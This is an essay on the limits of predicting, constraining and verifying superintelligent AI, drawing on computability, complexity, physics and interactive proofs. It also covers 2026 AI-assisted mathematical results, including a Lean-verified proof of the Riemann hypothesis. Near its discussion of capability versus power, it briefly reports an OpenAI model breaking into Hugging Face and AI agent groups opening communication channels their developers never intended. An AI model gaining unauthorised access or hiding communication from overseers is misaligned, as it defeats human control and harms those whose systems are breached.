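Where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out a single checker that can correctly decide whether any given program is harmless. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is harmless, such as one that just prints "hello" and stops.

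The theorem also assumes that the checker must always give a verdict. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it does give one. A cautious company could run only the programs such a checker approved, but it would have to reject many harmless programs along with the dangerous ones.

Real computers also have limited memory, while the theorem assumes that programs can use as much as they like. A machine with limited memory and no outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a checker could in principle run it until it does one or the other. This is impractical because even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

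### Is there a shortcut?

A deadline removes the problem of programs that run forever. If a system must act within an hour, anyone with a copy and an equally fast computer can find out what it will do by running the copy for up to an hour, though a prediction that took only a minute would be much more useful.

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that no method can always provide such a shortcut. For a given time limit, there are problems that no program can solve within it but that a computer can solve with enough extra time.

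The proof relies on a program that contradicts predictions about itself. Suppose a predictor needs one minute to forecast the yes-or-no answer of any program that runs for up to an hour. Someone could write a program that submits its own code to the predictor, waits a minute for the forecast and then gives the opposite answer. The program would finish well within the hour, and the forecast would be wrong.

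The full proof uses one program to contradict every program that keeps to a time limit. It takes a program's code as input, runs that program on that same code until the limit, and gives the opposite answer. Every program that keeps to the limit therefore disagrees with it on at least one input, the program's own code. The contradicting program needs somewhat more time than the limit. In the standard mathematical model of a computer, it needs more by a small factor that grows like the logarithm of the limit.

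This result has little to do with intelligence. If a three-year-old hears a prediction of what she will do before she acts, she can make it false by doing something else. The theorem also shows only that some programs have no shortcut, and many others do. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute. We can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn.

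It is sometimes possible to predict a system's large-scale behaviour without predicting every detail. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, nobody can predict every cell without running the whole process, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduced the large-scale pattern. This is similar to predicting the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, although nobody has shown that a superintelligence's behaviour would simplify in the same way.

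### Legg's theorem

A forecaster could also predict a system from its past behaviour, without using its code. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how complicated a program has to be to do this well in general. His predictors guess each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

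For any predictor, there is a sequence that it never learns. Take a very simple predictor that starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. To defeat it, make every digit the opposite of its guess:

| Digit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is very simple, but this predictor will always get its next term wrong. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same method produces another sequence that it always gets wrong.

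The sequence that defeats a predictor is never much more complex than the predictor, because describing it takes only the predictor's own program and the instruction "do the opposite". A predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to some level of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something) must therefore have roughly that much complexity itself. Legg also proved that such predictors exist and needn't be much more complex than this. He therefore answers no to the question in his title, because a short program can't be a powerful predictor of everything.

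His second result is that, above a certain level of complexity, mathematicians working from a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if it does. Suppose they could prove this of a predictor for sequences up to a complexity of a billion bits. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor. That program would be a description of the predictor far shorter than a billion bits. But by the first result, the predictor's shortest description must be about a billion bits long.

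Both results concern predictors that must eventually be perfect on every sequence in a huge class. Predicting what one AI will do next week is a much narrower problem, and some mistakes are tolerable. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to how hard a system is for people to predict. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its training program, together with the random numbers used in training, completely describes the finished player and could be quite short. But anyone who wanted to know how AlphaZero would play would still have to run the training.

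Legg's theorem rules out a simple, general formula for predicting minds. The theorem also applies to people if a brain is a predictor that a computer could in principle imitate. Such a brain would never learn to predict some sequences only slightly more complex than itself, although a brain is so complex that this limit may not matter much.

### Systems built for analysis

All three results rely on the worst case among all possible programs, but engineers don't have to build the worst case. They can look for designs whose behaviour they can analyse, much as bridge engineers, who have no formula for the strength of an arbitrary heap of steel, choose shapes whose strength they can calculate.

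The same approach works for some software. In 2009 Australian researchers announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem didn't prevent this, because they had designed seL4 with the proof in mind. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof was many times longer.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff suggest that people who can't predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than its designers may still be able to predict the consequences of running it "by inspecting its design". Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could see from the way it searched through possible moves that it was trying to win.

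This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems make a safe superintelligence impossible, but it is less reassuring about the systems companies actually build. A large language model is produced by training, and no part of its code specifies its goals. A proof also needs an exact specification, such as "never move a bishop like a knight", and "never harm anyone" is too vague to serve as one.

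Competition may also discourage analysable designs. Vinge argued in 1993 that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, so people would prefer the more dangerous kind. He gave no evidence that the difference in capability would be large, and it might shrink if proofs became easier to produce. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in software verification and language models now makes self-modifying programs worth reconsidering. She proposes that every modification should carry a proof, so that people can still establish properties of the whole system after it changes.

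### Trusting a successor

Like Deep Blue's programmers, a machine that designs a better machine can't expect to predict everything its successor will do. If it could, it would hardly need the successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about the results of running such a system without knowing its exact outputs. The designer has to use general statements, such as "every action it takes will have such-and-such a property", instead of listing the actions.

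The problem also arises within a single agent. An agent that decides to think for another minute is relying on a later version of itself whose conclusions it doesn't yet know. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* uses the name "Vingean agent" for anything that can choose an action without having fully planned its later ones, as people do when they take a job.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes a natural plan for building a successor. An agent, A, wants to build a more capable agent, B, to help it reach a goal. Both use the same logic, L, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving things. A programs B to act only after proving in L that the action will help. A doesn't know what B will do, but hopes to conclude that any action B takes will help, because B will have proved this in L and whatever L proves is true.

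A can't justify the step "whatever L proves is true" because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, such as "this action will help", L can prove "if L proves S, then S is true" only if L can already prove S.

The proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Let T be the statement "if L proves T, then S is true", and assume that L can prove "if L proves S, then S is true".

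1. If L proved T, it could also prove that it had proved T. Putting the two together, it could prove S.
2. L can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if L proves T, then L proves S".
3. With the assumption about S, this gives "if L proves T, then S is true". But that statement is T, so L has now proved T.
4. By step 1, L therefore proves S.

Löb's theorem means that L can prove "if L proves S, then S is true" only if L can prove S. This defeats A's plan to trust B's proofs, because A can't produce all of them itself. If L could prove this for every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1, it could prove 0 = 1 and would be worthless. The difficulty remains for reasoners with limited memory and speed, because a version of the theorem holds for them too.

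A could trust B if A used a stronger logic, consisting of B's logic L plus the axiom "whatever L proves is true". But B, which has only L, would have to give its own successor a still weaker logic in order to trust it. If A started with a hundred layers of such axioms, they would run out after a hundred generations. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, even though the machines are supposed to improve.

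*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes a different solution, in which the agent believes that its logic correctly describes the world but doesn't add this belief to its axioms. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that this changes anything, since the same proofs seem to apply to an agent with such a belief. If the belief affects what the agent concludes, the logic and the belief together are in effect a new logic, which can't prove its own correctness either.

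An agent can also trust its future self too much. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that there are solutions to both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but calls them unsatisfactory.

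It is unclear how much this matters for the AI that companies build now. Developers judge a new model by testing it, not by requiring a proof from the old model, and people trust their own reasoning without proof that it is sound. An agent that accepts 99.9% confidence in its successor doesn't need the blanket guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out. It still needs a reason for that confidence, and a successor very unlike its predecessor may have no useful track record.

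Some later work drops the requirement of certainty and tries to measure the error. *Tiling Without Omniscience* considers an agent that is slightly wrong about whether its future self will pick the best action. In this model, the error carries over into the agent's decision about whether to modify itself, but doesn't grow. The error shrinks towards zero only if the agent learns enough about its future choices, which the result doesn't guarantee.

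## Limits that hold for any superintelligence

We can identify some things that no system could do, however intelligent, even though nobody can list everything a superintelligence could do. Physics limits how much it could compute with a given amount of energy. Experiments take time, and measurements are never exact. Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no quick solution and others have no solution at all. AIXI is also an upper bound on intelligence, but it is too abstract to rule out any particular feat.

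### Energy and the speed of light

No signal travels faster than light, so the parts of a mind spread over a large area have to wait for messages from each other. A message sent along the Earth's surface needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world. A brain emulation running at a million times human speed would experience that delay as more than eighteen hours. Such a mind would have to do most of its thinking in one place, or divide it among parts that can work independently between messages.

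Computing also has a minimum energy cost. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to:

1.38 × 10^(−23) × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules

A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is a billion joules a second, so it allows about 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures a second.

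Real computers use far more energy than this minimum. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) reports that Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2023, used 21 megawatts to do about 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second. Each operation used as much energy as erasing four billion bits at Landauer's minimum, far more bits than an operation on two 64-bit numbers has to erase. The minimum is lower in a colder machine, and it doesn't apply to "reversible" computing, which erases nothing, although Stiefel and Coggan doubt that reversible computing could run fast enough to be useful.

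Stiefel and Coggan argued that superintelligence on present hardware would need too much energy to be possible. They estimated its power use by multiplying the brain's 12 watts by the inefficiency of computers relative to brains (2.7 × 10^13), by the world's eight billion people, and by three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

12 × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 watts

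That is trillions of times what all US power stations can produce. Even a machine that only had to outperform one person would need about 800 times US generating capacity.

The argument depends almost entirely on the inefficiency figure, which comes from a Swiss project that simulated part of a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Its computers needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. The figure measures the resources needed to imitate a brain, which can far exceed those needed to do the brain's work. Estimating a pocket calculator's power use the same way would give the output of a power station, because simulating a person doing the sum would take that much power.

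Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection, replying that a machine as intelligent as a brain must do about as much computation as the brain does, however it works. They also set aside AI's successes in "limited domains". Those successes were easier to set aside in 2023 than they are now, when a model can solve a long-standing mathematical problem with about three hours of computing. The human brain runs on 12 watts, so human intelligence is physically possible at that power.

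### Waiting for experiments

A superintelligence would have to wait for the results of any experiment it couldn't simulate accurately enough. Genewein and colleagues give weather, living things, economies and societies as examples. Building things also takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be physically impossible.

How long an experiment takes depends partly on its design. Suppose a superintelligence wants to test a drug that halves the death rate of sixty-year-olds, which is normally very roughly 1% a year. If 1,000 people take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo, it should expect about five deaths in the drug group and ten in the placebo group after a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 people in each group, it should expect about 500 and 1,000 deaths, and the drug's effect would be unmistakable.

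But more people would not help with every question. Even a superintelligence would have to wait forty years to observe directly whether the drug keeps sixty-year-olds alive to a hundred. It might find a blood test that predicts the answer sooner, but it would need evidence that the test was reliable.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so predicting it far ahead would require impossibly precise measurements. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead anyone could predict a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, with gaps of at least 5 cm between them.

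Imagine two balls that start almost exactly together. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they leave at slightly different angles and drift apart on the way to the next disk. Heninger shows that each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least 2L/R, which is 5. If they start one atom's width apart, about 10^(−10) metres, then after twelve bounces they are this far apart:

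5^12 × 10^(−10) = 0.024 metres

The two balls are now 2.4 cm apart, more than the radius of a disk, so one could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it completely. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and making the measurement a million times more precise adds only eight or nine. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

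In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to question the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in virtually every domain. There may be hardly any headroom in tasks that require predicting a chaotic system. AI Impacts adds that people can often still predict a chaotic system's statistics. For example, nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

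Heninger notes that good pinball players do well anyway. They keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that brings it back. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way. Another commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that a superintelligence could choose plans that don't depend on predicting anything unpredictable.

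Chaos can even help an agent that can intervene. Heninger's limit applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch. If a machine could nudge the ball between bounces, the effect of each nudge would also grow fivefold per bounce. A nudge of about a thousandth of a millimetre would move the ball by 2 cm six bounces later. The machine would have to measure the ball very precisely, but it would never have to predict more than a few bounces ahead.

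*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally well to humans. People face the same unpredictable weather as chimpanzees, yet they came to dominate the planet. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about pinball, which is correct.

### Perfect chess and superb chess

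Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board, and no superintelligence could change that.

Their theorem doesn't establish how hard perfect play is on the ordinary board, because that board has a fixed size. By one estimate, it allows about 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A gigawatt computer running at Landauer's limit and erasing only one bit per position would need more than forty million years to go through them all. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a superintelligence will not be able to play provably perfect chess. They are very likely right, but nobody has proved that chess has no shortcuts. When a Canadian team solved draughts in 2007, it had to examine only about one position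 in five million.

Superb chess takes very little computation, so a program on a phone can beat the world champion even though perfect play is infeasible to compute. Genewein and colleagues think many other tasks can also be done very well with little computation, so proving that a perfect solution is out of reach may reveal very little about what a superintelligence could achieve.

In the 1990s, researchers proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is extremely hard in general, even in a simplified model. These proofs concern the worst possible sequences. Natural proteins have evolved to fold reliably, so the proofs did not rule out an AI system like AlphaFold, which predicts their shapes.

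A useful limit would therefore have to show that even a *good* answer cannot be reached. Such results are much rarer. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems there is no way to know in advance how good the approximations can be. They compare this to data compression, where there is a proven limit to how small a file can get without losing information, but no general method can predict how much worse the file will get at half that size. The only way to find out is to try every shorter program.

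One of OpenAI's October results is a limit of this rarer kind. An OpenAI model proved the *Unique Games Conjecture*, according to *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026). The conjecture concerns a large set of simple equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. Under the conjecture, finding a solution that satisfies just 1% of the equations is "NP-hard", even if some solution satisfies 99% of them. This means that a fast general method for finding such a solution would also give fast methods for every problem whose answers are easy to check, so P would equal NP.

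The same release has consequences for more familiar problems. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so as to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee more than that, even if a superintelligence designs it. But 87.8% may be enough in most cases, and it is often possible to do better, because the limit applies only to the hardest guest lists.

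### Believed limits and proved ones

Many of the limits that computer scientists relied on before 2026 were unproven, and were believed because decades of effort had failed to beat them. Multiplication is the clearest case. The method children learn takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, or a trillion steps if each has a million digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n log n steps would be enough, which is about 20 million for numbers of that size. Harvey and van der Hoeven gave a method that achieves this in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

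Most experts believed that nobody would ever multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps. In *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition*, Harvey and van der Hoeven (2025) could prove this only by assuming that swapping the rows and columns of a table of 0s and 1s is as slow as it seems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a method that takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. If it works on the type of theoretical computer that Harvey and van der Hoeven had in mind, their assumption about tables is false too.

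The speedup is tiny for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Aaronson gives the new number of steps as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Taken literally, this would save less than one step in a trillion on a signal with a trillion data points. *New Math from OpenAI* describes the multiplication method as impractical.

AI models helped disprove other beliefs in the same month. Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, with help from an Anthropic model, found a faster way to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. It takes about n^1.9992 steps. Experts had thought for half a century that the exponent had to be 2. For a billion numbers, the new method saves less than 2% of the steps. An OpenAI model also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long the hardest puzzles must take to solve.

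No amount of intelligence can get around a proved limit. On 24 November OpenAI published a method for computing the Fourier transform in about n√(log n) operations, instead of the usual n log n, and a proof that nobody can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that the proof applies to *linear circuits*, which may only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5, so the new method could need less than a quarter as many operations if the hidden constants are similar.

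The proof doesn't apply to a program that breaks the model's rules. For example, if a program started with the information that a recording contained only three notes, it could skip most of the computation.

The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with school mathematics. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion terms. A shortcut computes the determinant in under a thousand multiplications, but for decades nobody knew whether the permanent had a comparable one.

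The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. This result is far stronger than what people could prove before. *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* describes Aaronson's excitement in August about a new lower bound of n² log log n, which is only slightly more than the n² steps needed to read the table.

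The theorem doesn't give how much computation any particular table requires, such as a 100-by-100 one, and it covers only exact calculation by arithmetic. In the early 2000s, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a reasonably efficient way to estimate the permanent of any table without negative numbers, as accurately as anyone likes.

| Limit | Status before 2026 | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
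|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying n-digit numbers takes n log n steps | Widely believed | False, by a tiny margin | |
| Finding three numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps | Widely believed | False, by a small margin | |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Disputed | Proved | All fast methods, unless P equals NP |
| Fourier transform takes n√(log n) operations | Unknown | Proved | Linear circuits |
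| The permanent has no fast formula (VP ≠ VNP) | Widely believed | Proved | Exact calculation by arithmetic |
| P ≠ NP | Widely believed | Open | |

Sometimes a limit is stricter than people had thought. The usual way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and many researchers hoped to get the exponent down to 2. OpenAI's model got it down to 2.25 in October, then in November produced a proof that it can't go lower. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. The two claims can't both be right, and OpenAI's main result has a computer-checked proof.

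Mathematicians have proved only weak limits on ordinary computers, so they can rule out very little about what a fast enough computer could do with the right program. In the November paper on tables, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a further result that OpenAI hadn't announced. Checking a list of n entries for duplicates takes slightly more than n logic gates, by a factor that grows like a power of log n. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, earlier results of this kind had never shown that a comparable problem needs more than a fixed number of gates per entry.

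People also tend to read too much into a proof. When an AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos announced that the dream of "quantum supremacy" was dead. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, replied that the theorem rules out one type of quantum speed-up, which most specialists never expected to exist. The theorem does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which would break much of today's encryption.

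### Questions that no proof can settle

Logic sets limits that don't depend on speed. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Rice's theorem and the undecidability of Turing's halting problem are related limits.

The "Busy Beaver" numbers are a concrete example. BB(n) is the most steps that any program of size n, measured in a standard way, runs before stopping. Programs that run forever don't count. BB(5) is known, and is about 47 million steps. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the usual axioms of mathematics can't determine BB(8000). After a series of AI-assisted improvements in October 2026, Elliot Glazer lowered this to BB(230).

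A superintelligence that used the same axioms could not prove the value of BB(230) either. It could adopt stronger axioms, but it would need some reason to trust them, and they would still leave later Busy Beaver numbers undetermined. This limit is absolute, but it may never matter in practice, because designing a drug or running a company does not require knowing BB(230).

### Could it cure ageing?

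Genewein and colleagues list most of these limits but concede that it is hard to tell from them whether a superintelligence could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate and wildlife.

The limits that hold for any superintelligence may still allow a cure for ageing. Thermodynamics doesn't forbid repairing a body, because a body can take in energy and get rid of waste. Chaos makes it impossible to predict every molecule, but doctors can treat an infection without such predictions, and curing ageing may not require them either. Some of the design problems could be extremely hard in the worst case, as protein folding is, and still have good solutions in practice. Long trials would delay a cure but wouldn't rule it out.

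Examples from nature are often more informative than theorems. Bowhead whales can probably live for more than two hundred years, so physics allows a mammal to live that long. This is decent evidence that humans could live much longer than they do now. It doesn't show that anyone could extend the life of an adult whose body has already aged by that much, and the only way to find out may be to try.

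### How much room is there above people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people are already close to these limits at many tasks. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they write that there are relatively few real-world tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. At other tasks, much of the error comes from chance, which nobody can remove. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

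Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. They think people rule the planet because of their technology rather than their brains, and that a very capable AI would be dangerous mainly if people gave it a lot of power. They therefore want to limit what AI systems can access. Genewein and colleagues treat it as a serious possibility that, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, even AGI would change the world only about as much as the internet did, and slowly enough for societies to adapt. In a joint piece later in 2025 with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that sufficiently strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology.

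Some tasks surely have low ceilings, as pinball does. But a small advantage can be worth a lot if it can be used many times. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it still makes money every year from an edge of a few per cent. A forecaster who is right 52% of the time could place 10,000 even bets and expect to win 400 more than they lost, with almost no chance of ending up behind. In a real market the edge would shrink as other traders copied it, but it wouldn't have to last long to be valuable.

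The mathematics of 2026 counts against the idea that tasks like chess are rare. Research mathematics is a real job, and AI surpassed the best people at much of it within months. Multiplication is a more mixed example. Experts misjudged how much improvement was possible, but only very slightly. Neither case has much bearing on elections or persuasion, where chance and other people's choices matter more, so Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about those two subjects could still prove correct.

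Their distinction between capability and power looks weaker. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face got access nobody had given it. Genewein and colleagues describe a wider pattern, in which groups of AI agents that can't reach a goal by normal means start to coordinate and sometimes open communication channels their developers never intended. A system good enough at hacking can acquire some power by itself, so keeping power away from it depends on security it can't break.

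A proved limit could be useful at least in software security. If a program has been proved to meet its specification, as the operating-system kernel seL4 has, no superintelligence can make it violate that specification as long as the hardware works as the proof assumes. Most software has no such proof, and a proof can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

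## Whether people could check and understand its work

People could do three different things with a result from a superintelligence: *confirm* that it is right, *follow* the reasoning that leads to it, or *see why* it works, well enough to understand how anyone would have thought of it.

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. In the well-known version of the story, he multiplied the two factors on a blackboard and sat down without speaking. The audience could confirm the result but couldn't tell from the blackboard how he had found the factors, which he later said had taken him three years of Sundays.

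### Why checking can be easier than finding

Multiplying Cole's factors by hand takes 108 single-digit multiplications. Finding the smaller factor by trying every number in turn would take nearly 200 million divisions. If a superintelligence factored a much larger number, anyone with a laptop could check the result by multiplying the factors.

Other claims have no short answer to write down. A proof that White can force a win from some chess position may have to cover every reply Black could make, and there may be too many to list. An *interactive proof* avoids this by letting the person checking the claim ask random questions.

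Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks if he swapped them. If the socks were identical, the friend could only guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of twenty right answers in a row would be about one in a million. If the friend does get twenty in a row right, the man can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he still can't see the difference.

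In the general version, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* who has little. The prover may lie. A good method lets an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim, but gives a dishonest prover almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

One such method checks a very long sum. Take the formula x + y + 3xy, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 7 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 5, so the claim is true. With a hundred unknowns there would be about 10^30 values, far too many to add, so the verifier does this instead:

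1. The prover adds up over y alone, which leaves the formula 5x + 1. The verifier checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 1 + 6 = 7.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. Since 5x + 1 is then 51, the prover must now show that the original formula with x = 10 adds up to 51 over y.
3. With x = 10 the formula becomes 31y + 10. The verifier checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 10 + 41 = 51.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, which gives 227, and puts x = 10 and y = 7 into the original formula. It also gives 10 + 7 + 210 = 227, so the verifier accepts.

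A prover who claimed that the total was 8 would have to send a false formula at step 1, such as 6x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula and the true one will almost certainly give different values at a random x. The prover then has another false claim to defend in the next round. This continues for one round per unknown, so a hundred unknowns need only a hundred rounds, and the verifier can work out the last claim alone.

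In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and others, proved the theorem IP = PSPACE. It means that a weak verifier can test an all-powerful prover, by questioning it, on any problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They include deciding who wins a version of chess on a very large board, if there is a sensible limit on the length of the game. But the verifier may learn that White can win but not how.

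### Questions without a good check

An interactive proof needs an exactly stated question. Nobody can write a formula for whether a tax reform will reduce poverty, because the answer depends on how millions of people respond. If a superintelligence recommended the reform, economists could look for mistakes in its reasoning, but they would have to wait years to see whether the reform reduced poverty.

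Many questions are easy to check in only one direction. An AI can prove that a program has a security flaw by breaking in, but a failed break-in is very weak evidence that the program has no flaws. Certainty would require a formal proof like the one for seL4. Similarly, a drug can turn out to be dangerous within days, but confirming its long-term safety takes much longer.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for a real check. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When its suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45.5%. People would probably do no better at judging a thousand-page plan from a machine that was usually right.

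A second AI could help by looking for faults in the first one's work, since a fault is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and showed that in theory such a debate could settle any question in PSPACE. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge can reliably decide the last small point in dispute. In a debate about a tax reform, that point might be what voters will want in ten years, which the judge may be unable to decide.

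### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Checking works best in mathematics, where people could confirm a result from November 2026 long before they understood it. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that the zeta function, a formula closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

The Riemann hypothesis matters because it limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. A standard formula estimates about 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 for a million.

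Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved it. Alpöge chose the approach. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the key steps. One was to use a chain of transformations called theta lifts, with about √X links for a sum over primes up to X, so a sum over primes up to a million would use roughly a thousand links.

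Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* notes that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The work went quickly, and Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from a related OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November.

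Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, and did not publish an ordinary paper. His note put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 pages.

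The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had already compiled the code and obtained the same result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the fastest checking program at three minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. A person who spent five seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about eight years just to read the code.

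On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two shorter versions, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 76,000 lines, and the other has about 300,000 and is meant to be easier to read. Both prove everything the original did, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

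Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof without AI. It runs to more than 900 pages in ordinary mathematical language that people can read, but they haven't confirmed it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through the draft. By contrast, people confirmed Alpöge's proof in a day without reading it.

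### What a proof checker guarantees

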